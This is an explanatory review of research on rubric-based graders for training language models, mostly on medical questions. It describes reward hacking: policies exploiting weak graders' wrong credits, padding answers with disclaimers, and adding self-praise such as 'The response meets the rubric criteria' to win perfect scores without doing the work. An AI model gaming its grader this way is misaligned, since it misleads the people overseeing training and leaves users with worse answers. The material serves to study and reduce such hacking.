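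In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 52,000 physician verdicts. Its average macro-F1 rose from 0.777 to 0.826, and it then agreed with physicians more than GPT-5.1 did. The yes-or-no labels probably did not teach it much medicine. They more likely taught it how physicians grade, such as how literally to read a criterion and how much to accept as implied. The test answers came from models the grader had not seen in training, but the 250 cases were apparently the same, so the grader could also have learned which criteria physicians usually mark as met.

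A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other by judging replies correctly, without imitating them. Suppose a criterion has a definite answer and two physicians each misjudge 15 of 100 replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 75 replies, while a grader that makes no mistakes will agree with each physician on 85.

Now suppose that ten of the mistakes are shared, because both physicians give credit to ten replies that sound authoritative but lack the required advice. The perfect grader still agrees with each physician on 85 replies. A grader that also gives credit to those ten, but grades the other 90 correctly, agrees with each physician on 95. Choosing the grader with higher agreement would therefore mean choosing the one with approval bias.

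Agreement with physicians does rule out some bad graders. A grader that rewarded only length would match physicians poorly, unless physicians also rewarded length. Measuring agreement can therefore reveal only the habits that physicians don't share. Sensitivity tests avoid this problem because the researcher knows the correct verdict without asking a physician.

### Cases where the facts and the experts differ

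To distinguish a grader that checks facts from one that predicts experts' verdicts, researchers need cases where the experts are wrong and other evidence shows it. Guidelines are one source of such cases. Zhao and colleagues linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a dated version of its source, so readers can check the claim. But they validated the grader's verdicts against physicians' votes. A more revealing test would count how often the grader agrees with the passage when most physicians contradict it.

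In their results, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.968 and the physicians' was 0.962 on clinical calculations, where arithmetic gives the answer. On whether an answer had applied the evidence properly to the patient, these fell to 0.848 and 0.801. The overall score of 0.930 doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to follow the advice in *AI Consilium* (2026) to validate a grader separately on each criterion. Physicians probably make more mistakes when applying evidence than when doing arithmetic, so a grader that checks facts and one that imitates physicians should differ most on applying evidence.

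Agnoli and colleagues ran something close to an independent check on the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against HealthBench's rubrics, and another model judged whether the web pages each summary cited supported its statements. The rubric's accuracy scores were unrelated to this support. If both measured truth, we would expect some correlation. However, a true statement can have a bad citation, and the rubric criteria may concern different statements from the ones with citations, so this is only weak evidence against the grader.

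Mistakes in rubrics offer another test. Hisada and colleagues found that one HealthBench rubric deducts 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should give. Another rubric both awards 7 points and deducts 10 for stopping the same medicine. A grader that checks would mark the first-aid criterion as met whenever the instructions appear, even if a good answer loses 8 points as a result. A grader that approves might mark it as not met because the answer seems good and the criterion describes a fault. This would give a fairer total, but the grader would have ignored the criterion's wording. Hisada and colleagues corrected these mistakes and did not use them to test graders.

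Patient outcomes would be a stronger standard than guidelines or rubrics, but they are much harder to connect to a single criterion.

### Is expert agreement as factual as medicine gets?

Defenders of rubric graders can object that this standard is too strict for medicine. Expert committees write the guidelines, so a standard that excluded expert opinion would leave very few medical criteria. If most physicians interpret a criterion the same way, matching their verdicts may be as close to checking a fact as anyone can get.

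When HealthBench conversations had no missing information, physicians agreed on about 87% of cases, even when the medicine was uncertain. Criteria that physicians apply consistently are a much better basis for a reward than "genuinely helpful", and a developer who kept only those criteria would probably remove many of the vague ones.

Experts' agreement is evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't make the claim true. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 answers to a Japanese version of the conversation. None met the translated criterion, but 48 met a corrected one that required 119, Japan's ambulance number. A panel of Brazilian physicians could have unanimously endorsed the original criterion, and a grader that matched them perfectly would have failed every answer that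 gave the right number for Japan. Across all the criteria that the Japanese team modified, the verdict on the same answer changed 17.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% when the grader regraded answers against unchanged criteria.

The objection also defends the criteria, but the dispute is about the grader, which can reach the verdict physicians agree on without checking anything. The most informative test cases are replies that read well but that physicians agree do not meet the criterion. HealthBench has few of these, because by the figures above both physicians marked the criterion as not met in only about one case in eight, and many of those replies presumably read badly too. A developer could report agreement on these cases separately, which would reveal more about approval bias than a score averaged over every verdict.

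## What happens to grading errors when a model is trained against them?

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much more common a grader's errors become when a model is trained against that grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one copy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

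Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a reference panel, whose verdicts were never used in the reward. Before training, they compared several possible graders with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. The table shows four of these graders.

| Grader | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrong credit | Wrong denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
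| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medicine | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Science | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates. Each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so the figures must be shares of all verdicts. The chance that a grader credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet is therefore higher than the false-positive figure in the table.

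### How often were new credits wrong?

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on the same 300 prompts per field and looked at the criteria it had just started to earn. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the training grader gives credit now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel models reject the criterion, and let w be its weight. Then

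exploitation rate = Σ w N J / Σ w N

which is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. If even one panel model accepts the criterion, the credit doesn't count as wrong.

Under the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The panel scored these larger policies higher than the 7-billion-parameter policy, but a similar share of their new credits was wrong.

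A 39% error rate may seem incompatible with a grader that agreed with the panel on 83% of verdicts, but the two figures have different denominators. Suppose that the grader and the panel give these 1,000 verdicts before training:

| | Panel: met | Panel: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 250 | 100 |
| Grader: not met | 70 | 580 |

The grader and the panel agree on 830 of 1,000 verdicts, mostly because both say the answers miss 580 of the criteria. After 25 steps of training, the grader credits 100 of those 580. The panel agrees that the new answers meet 61 of them but rejects the other 39. The exploitation rate is therefore 39%, although agreement across all 1,000 verdicts has fallen only from 83% to 79%. The share of criteria the grader credits has risen by 10 points, and the share the panel credits has risen by about 6.

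The exploitation rate can also rise without the policy finding new ways to mislead the grader. If the grader judges a criterion unreliably, small changes in the answer can make it withdraw credit and later restore it, and each restored credit counts as new. Once real improvements become rare, restored credits make up a larger share of the new credits.

The rewards are better evidence that wrong credit accumulated. In medicine, the weak grader's score kept rising until about the end of training, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. When the strong grader was used, its score and the panel's moved closely together.

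HealthBench gave a similar result, with GPT-4.1 grading answers to 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the policy trained with the weak grader lost 25% of its gain after step 200, but their figures give 19%. Either way, it finished well above where it started. Most of what it learned from an unreliable grader therefore seems to have been real improvement, at least as judged by GPT-4.1.

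The two graders' agreement with human experts would have given little indication of how much they differed in training. On about 3,200 verdicts per field, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 against the experts was 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science, compared with 0.802 and 0.801 for GPT-OSS-120B. But during training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The experts had judged answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against either grader.

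The panel's members scored about 0.80 on the same test, no better than the strong training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound because they count a credit as wrong only when the panel unanimously rejects it. The rates are a lower bound only if those rejections are correct, and experts might pass some of the rejected answers.

### What did the graders wrongly credit?

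The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described each one without mentioning the error's topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented and use one criterion from the root canal rubric, "tells the patient to see a dentist or doctor today about the swelling".

| Type of error | Share | A reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
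| Only part of the requirement is present | 36.0% | Tells the patient to see a dentist, but not when |
| The grader infers something the reply leaves out | 34.6% | Warns that neck swelling can become dangerous within hours, but never says to go |
| The reply is related but doesn't match | 29.4% | Explains at length how dental infections cause swelling |

Every grader's prompt included an instruction to return "true" only if the answer met all parts of a criterion. In the largest subtype, which accounts for 32.9% of the errors, graders violated this instruction by accepting answers that met only one of two required conditions.

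The mix of error types barely changed during training and was almost the same across fields and for both graders. The policy apparently wrote more of the near misses that the weak grader already accepted, rather than finding a new way to exploit it.

However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and it saw the panel's reasons when it described each error. It was asked only why the training grader had failed. Some of the inferred content may have been clear enough for a physician to accept, since physicians disagree about how much an answer may leave implicit.

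### Answers that praise themselves

An answer can also earn credit more crudely, by saying that it is good. He, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an early example in *AdvancedIF*, where they trained models to follow complex instructions. They found that some answers contained stray text and long self-evaluations that misled the grader, so they added two criteria to penalise this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* by Huang and colleagues (2025) among other reports of similar problems.

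In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much such claims can raise rubric scores. They compared two ways of preparing a small model for rubric training. One model first imitated answers that a larger model had written while seeing the rubric. The other wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's predictions of each next token (a word or part of a word). Both then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

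After 600 training steps on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second model's for referring to the rubric or describing their own quality. The first model may have learned this from the answers it imitated, which the larger model had written to satisfy the rubric.

One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The first model's answer got a perfect score of 1.000, but the published excerpt describes a derivation without giving one. The excerpt includes a claimed length of "at least 7000 words" and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The second model's answer, which included equations, scored 0.648.

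Wang and colleagues then instructed Qwen3-32B not to give credit for such claims alone and had it regrade the flagged answers. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. Very few of the second model's answers were regraded, so it is a poor control, and some of the first model's drop may come from the grader being stricter in general. But that drop averaged about 0.57 per flagged answer, which is a lot for strictness alone to explain. Qwen3-32B could evidently detect much of the missing content when instructed what not to accept.

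### What happens when researchers add a bias on purpose?

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell how much harm one bias does. The environment CHERRL, which *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces, solves this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and a second only looks for a chosen feature. The reward is

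reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Having the feature therefore earns as much as half of a full rubric score.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run used one of four features: particular words or phrases, polite or reassuring closings, self-praise, or a fixed format. They marked the start of reward hacking as the step at which the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The table shows these steps and the final scores on HealthBench and on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

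| Added bias | Start on HealthBench | HealthBench score | Start on VerInstruct | IFBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | – | 33.3 |
| Particular wording | 91 | 44.4 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Polite closings | 68 | 43.2 | No hacking | – |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Fixed format | No hacking | – | 301 | 27.3 |

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most harm, leaving the model well below its starting scores on both tests. Polite closings did less harm but prevented almost all of the improvement the model would otherwise have made on HealthBench.

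The policy found a bias sooner when the odds of the feature appearing in good answers were higher relative to its odds in poor ones. The researchers measured this ratio over the first 60 steps. On HealthBench, it was 1.02 for polite closings, 0.91 for particular wording and 0.57 for self-praise, and the policy found them in that order. The same pattern held on VerInstruct, but with only three cases in each dataset, it could be a coincidence.

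No hacking appeared for polite closings on VerInstruct or for the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suggest this is because the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks. Training can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, so a grader bias that is harmless in one run can still cause hacking in a longer run or with another policy.

CHERRL shows how a biased reward affects training, but it doesn't show that real graders have these biases. Its added bonus is also large and applies every time the feature appears, whereas a real grader's bias is probably weaker and less consistent. On HealthBench, reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed reward hacking through particular wording from step 91 to step 133, but didn't prevent it.

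### What reduces the damage?

A stronger grader helped most in these experiments. GPT-OSS-120B cut wrong credits to about a seventh, although it costs much more to run than GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel almost as often as the larger model, so it might offer much of the benefit for less money, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy with it. Better grading can't fix a poor rubric. Frontier models that didn't see the rubric usually preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained with the strong grader.

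In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a weak grader and changed the reward. At each training step, they removed a random share of the criteria, always leaving at least three, and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. This needs no extra grading.

Randomly removing criteria is meant to make shortcuts less dependable. Suppose one answer beats the group average by 1 point on a single criterion, while another beats it by 0.1 points on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers have an expected advantage of 0.5 points. But the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only about 0.16 for the second, so the signal favouring the first is much noisier. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

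They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and every 20 steps they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to separate test prompts. In medicine, without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak. The table gives the average scores from Claude between steps 400 and 600.

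| Policy size | Field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains may just be variation between runs. The 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout scored 26.2 in the table but 23.1 when Yang and colleagues repeated it, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to explain this way.

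Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The best scores with and without it were similar, and even with 50% dropout the largest model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

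Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. In one science rubric, three criteria reward calculating the same probability. If each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria as a group, which added another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical runs, where an earlier pair of runs favoured ordinary dropout.

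Developers could also stop training before the errors accumulate, if they knew when. Asking a panel of frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal that needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers per prompt, and calculate the probability the policy gives those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

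Δ is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy, without seeing the rubric, becomes more likely to write what it would write if it could see it. In the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak grader it gave no useful warning.

Stopping at the peak of Δ helped only slightly in practice. In the medical runs with the weak grader, it lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak. The signal would be more useful in a run like Yang and colleagues' science experiment, where quality fell sharply, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it on such a run. It also depends on the policy being able to write good answers when shown the rubric. In medicine, the untrained model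 already scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric, about twice the best score training achieved without it.

Some shortcuts are also visible in training logs. For the CHERRL runs, the researchers built an agent that compares early and late answers. It located the start of all six cases of hacking to within a few steps of the reference range. But all six involved repeated phrases or layouts, and near misses that differ from answer to answer would probably be harder to find.

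*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* instead tries to prevent exploitation by using exact checks wherever possible and showing the grader only what it needs for each criterion.

### Do the errors look like noise or approval?

The errors that grew under the weak grader must be at least partly systematic. If they were random, no kind of answer would trigger them more often than another, and the policy would have nothing to learn from them. But systematic errors aren't necessarily approval bias. Incomplete unit tests also produce errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

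After training, almost all the grading errors favour the answer. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of verdicts and wrongly denied it in 6.8%. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the same grader wrongly gave credit on 41.5% of criteria at step 600 and wrongly denied it on 2.5%. The comparison is rough because the policies, rubrics and reference judges differ. Training reinforces answers that get undeserved credit and discourages answers that are denied credit they deserve, so any predictable errors would come to favour the policy. The imbalance therefore does not show that the grader has an approval bias.

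The kinds of error are more informative. In 39% of Mahmoud and colleagues' cases, the grader either inferred a claim that the answer never made or accepted an answer on the right topic without checking the specific claim. Both errors reward an answer for being plausible rather than for stating the required fact, which is approval bias. In 33% of cases, the grader overlooked half of a requirement, which could just be careless reading. The self-praising answers are the clearest case of approval bias, because Qwen3-32B accepted their claims about themselves as evidence.

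The weak grader therefore had a substantial approval bias, and training increased its effect. The strong grader made the same kinds of error, but those errors didn't become a larger share of new credits over five passes through the training data. This makes the strong grader closer to an imperfect verifier, whose errors a policy can benefit from without making them more common. The result comes from one run in each field, with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained their larger policies only against the weak grader, so the strong grader's stability with a more capable policy is untested.

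## Who decides the criteria, and what do they leave out?

A rubric can express its author's preferences even if every criterion is a plain fact about the answer and the grader never makes a mistake. In the swollen-neck example, most of the points were for telling the patient to be seen today and to put off the trip. Reply B did only that and scored 0.68, while reply A scored −0.16. Suppose another author thinks patients mainly want an explanation and some treatment, and writes this rubric instead.

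| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that infection around the root can cause this pain | +10 | met | not met |
| Names a medicine and its dose | +7 | met | not met |
| Tells the patient to see a dentist or doctor today about the swelling | +4 | not met | met |

Reply A now scores 17/21, or 0.81, and reply B scores 0.19. All six verdicts are correct, and the ranking reversed only because a different author chose the criteria and the points. If two answers differ in a way that a grader can check, someone who prefers either one can write a rubric of checkable criteria that ranks it first.

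The grader checks facts that someone chose based on their preferences, but this reward still differs from a preference model's score. The rubric writer has to put the preference in writing before training, where other people can read it and object, and a policy can't earn the points for naming a dose by sounding confident.

### Where do criteria come from?

Physicians know which omissions are dangerous, but they can write local assumptions into their rubrics, as with the Brazilian emergency numbers in HealthBench. A rubric derived from a reference answer contains information the grader may lack, which helps in training, but it also contains the reference author's choices. A reply to the bicarbonate question that recommended a different but equally defensible treatment would lose the points for 150 mEq. If a model writes the rubric from the prompt alone, the criteria can draw only on that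 model's knowledge and its inferences about what the user wants. Criteria derived from raters' comparisons of paired answers can reflect the raters' quirks.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on the same prompts in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 expert questions in science and mathematics. For each set, they trained one copy with human-written rubrics, another with rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and a third with o3-mini's overall ratings and no rubric.

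| Test | Before training | Overall ratings | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New everyday prompts, human rubrics | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| New expert questions, human rubrics | 33.6 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 30.0 | 42.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 26.9 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
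| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 34.5 | 36.6 | 36.2 |

Human-written rubrics gave the best result on four of these six tests. Two of those four score answers against other human-written rubrics, which probably favours a policy trained on human-written ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which is scored with an answer key, the human rubrics had no advantage. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics could match physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer. The information used to write a rubric may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model writes it.

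The length-adjusted scores are more worrying. They estimate how often the AlpacaEval judge would prefer the policy's answers if both models' answers were equally long. Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary score from 30.0 to 46.4 but left the adjusted score almost unchanged. By this measure, the judge preferred the policy's answers more often after training because they were longer, even though people had written the criteria.

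### Is Rubric-ARM a preference model with a readable middle step?

Rubric-ARM, the system in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, learns its criteria from recorded preferences. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one. The system has a generator that writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and a judge that uses the prompt and rubric to choose between two answers. Both models are fine-tuned from Qwen3-8B.

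The rubric generator and the judge are first trained to imitate rubrics and judgments that other models produced. They then take turns training with reinforcement learning. While the judge trains, the generator stays fixed and supplies one rubric per prompt. The judge must comment on each criterion, justify its decision and choose an answer. Its reward is 1 if the choice matches the label, plus a bonus for following this format. While the generator trains, the judge stays fixed, and the reward for a rubric is 1 if the judge picks the preferred answer when using it and 0 if not.

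The researchers train the judge first because a generator whose rubrics still vary widely gives a noisy training signal. When they reversed the order, the system's average accuracy on tests of reward models fell from 74.8% to 72.4%.

For a prompt x and answers A and B, the probability that the whole system picks A is

P(A) = Σ_r G(r | x) × J(A | x, A, B, r)

where G is the probability that the generator writes rubric r, and J is the probability that the judge picks A when it uses that rubric. Adding up over all possible rubrics leaves a function that takes a prompt and two answers and returns the probability of preferring one, which is a preference model. Apart from the format bonus, training rewards only agreement with the labels. A judge could wrongly state that an answer meets a criterion and still earn the full reward, as long as its final choice was the expected one.

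The written rubric does affect the result, though. The generator writes the criteria without access to the answers, so it can't tailor them to the preferred one. In a published example, a user asks whether a thumb war is violent, and one of the two answers discusses armed conflict and ignores thumb wars. The generated rubric includes a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars directly, so the judge picks the other answer.

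*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave Rubric-ARM's rubrics to a different grader, GPT-4.1-mini, which judged each criterion separately and counted them all equally. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, these scores favoured the preferred answer 78.3% of the time, close to the 79.6% that Rubric-ARM achieved with its own judge. The figure was 74.7% when GPT-4.1-mini used rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the prompts. Much of what Rubric-ARM learned about raters' preferences therefore seems to be in the criteria. A grader can judge each criterion separately, and perhaps correctly, and still reproduce those preferences.

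Rubric-ARM's rubrics did much worse on mathematics and safety questions. They identified the better answer 67.8% of the time in mathematics, against 77.6% for Gemini's rubrics, and 74.1% of the time in safety, against 89.9%. The two generators are different models, so their training may not explain the whole gap. But one would expect this pattern if criteria learned from general preferences captured what people like in a chat better than what makes a calculation correct.

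Rubric-ARM can still be a good reward. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its choices raised the model's IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.4 and its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.2 to 42.5.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Leaving criteria out can do as much damage as choosing the wrong ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having a panel of three frontier models compare answers from a medical model, trained against their strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The training grader's mistakes in applying the rubric can't explain the contrast, because the panel's stronger models were now applying it.

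The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the criteria reward. Criteria that give credit for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something or for being correct throughout. If a criterion checks only whether an item is present, adding text can never lose a point that is graded correctly. In a chemistry example from Rezaei and colleagues, a rubric awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky.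 A reply that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility scores the same as one that stops there.

The policy accordingly met more of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the biggest rise for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the damage, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on a more balanced rubric for comparison. But in the editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward, which makes their explanation more likely.

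However, the judges without a rubric were giving overall preferences, the kind of judgment that rubrics are supposed to improve on. Their instructions also favoured the original model's shorter answers. They had to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness used the number of errors, not the error rate. One or two incorrect claims meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3. An answer with one error in 10 claims would therefore score higher than an answer with three errors in 30, although 10% of the claims are wrong in both.

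The model's answers nearly tripled in length over training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and compared the counts with the rubric scores for the same prompts. When the model met more presence-based criteria, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no correlation with the criteria met (−0.01).

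The count therefore supports the judges only in showing that a reader of the trained model's answers would see more false statements. It gives no evidence that satisfying more of these criteria made the policy less accurate per claim, and the 0.85 drop in factual correctness may largely reflect length. The count also depends on judgments of which claims were incorrect, probably made by a language model. The loss of conciseness is easier to confirm, because anyone can measure length. Counting claims can't settle whether a patient is better off with three times as much text at the same error rate, because that is a value judgment.

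The disagreement was milder on HealthBench prompts. Among the 718 pairs where both kinds of judging produced a winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68%, and judges without it preferred the original in 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is for avoiding faults or being correct. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges without a rubric never saw them, so the balance can't explain their milder verdict. A likelier reason is that the answers to these prompts grew less, by a factor of 1.7.

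A stronger grader still helped. In medicine, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak grader and by about 1 point after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The weak grader and the incomplete rubric evidently each contribute to the decline, so using a stronger grader prevents only part of it.

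### When the evidence supports no answer

Besides leaving things out, a rubric can require something false. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 questions that press for a definite conclusion. Each comes with a few documents that don't support one, so an honest answer has to explain what the evidence doesn't show.

One question asks for a single probability, with no hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospitalized patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric for the question. The rubric gave 15 points for stating one percentage, 15 for avoiding any expression of uncertainty, and 20 for giving the probability of prevention as 0.0%, on the grounds that no trial exists. But a lack of trials doesn't mean a drug has no effect.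 An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer saying the documents allow no estimate scored 36.

The generator copied the user's demands into the rubric and then invented a fact to satisfy them, so the user's wish for a confident number became checkable criteria worth 30 points. The grader wasn't necessarily at fault, since a program could check whether an answer contains "0.0%".

To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics from the questions and documents. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer meant to score highly, whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the rubric to score this answer and a fixed honest one. Claude Opus 5 also checked the first answer against a certificate, a list of the claims that the documents do and don't permit. The rubric failed if the first answer violated the certificate and scored at least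 as high as the honest one.

On the 150 questions that every generator attempted, rubrics failed in 8% to 26% of cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most robust rubrics and GPT-5.4-mini the least robust. Failure rates also varied widely by type of question. For three Claude generators, rubrics failed on 52% to 60% of the questions with too little evidence, but on none of those with a false premise.

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard questions, on which at least two of three generators had already failed. Failure rates on these questions ranged from 36% to 98%, but because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are a poor guide to how common failures are in general. Rubrics written directly from the certificates failed on none of the 45, so failure on these questions is avoidable. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64%, and seven of the 11 generators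 failed at least that often. The result for the certificate-based rubrics is limited because the same certificates were used for the final check, so an error in a certificate would have gone unnoticed.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the answers and the scores fixed, and changed only the model checking for violations. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models agreed on the 15 violations that Claude Opus 5 found, so the lowest figure is the safest, but no one has established which checker is right. In effect, the certificate is another rubric and the checker is another rubric grader. Capable models disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules even when the permitted and forbidden claims were written down.

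The study also deliberately used a strong adversary. In a small test without one, Claude Sonnet wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard questions without seeing the rubric, and the researchers picked the answer that scored highest under a rubric from Claude Opus. For 13 questions, at least one answer was honest, and a violating answer never scored highest. For the other five questions, there was no honest answer to pick. Generated rubrics can therefore work reasonably well for choosing among answers a model already writes. Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a rubric than this selection does, but unlike the adversary, the policy doesn't read the rubric, so neither test shows how often a policy would find these flaws during training.

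### Can developers repair the rubrics?

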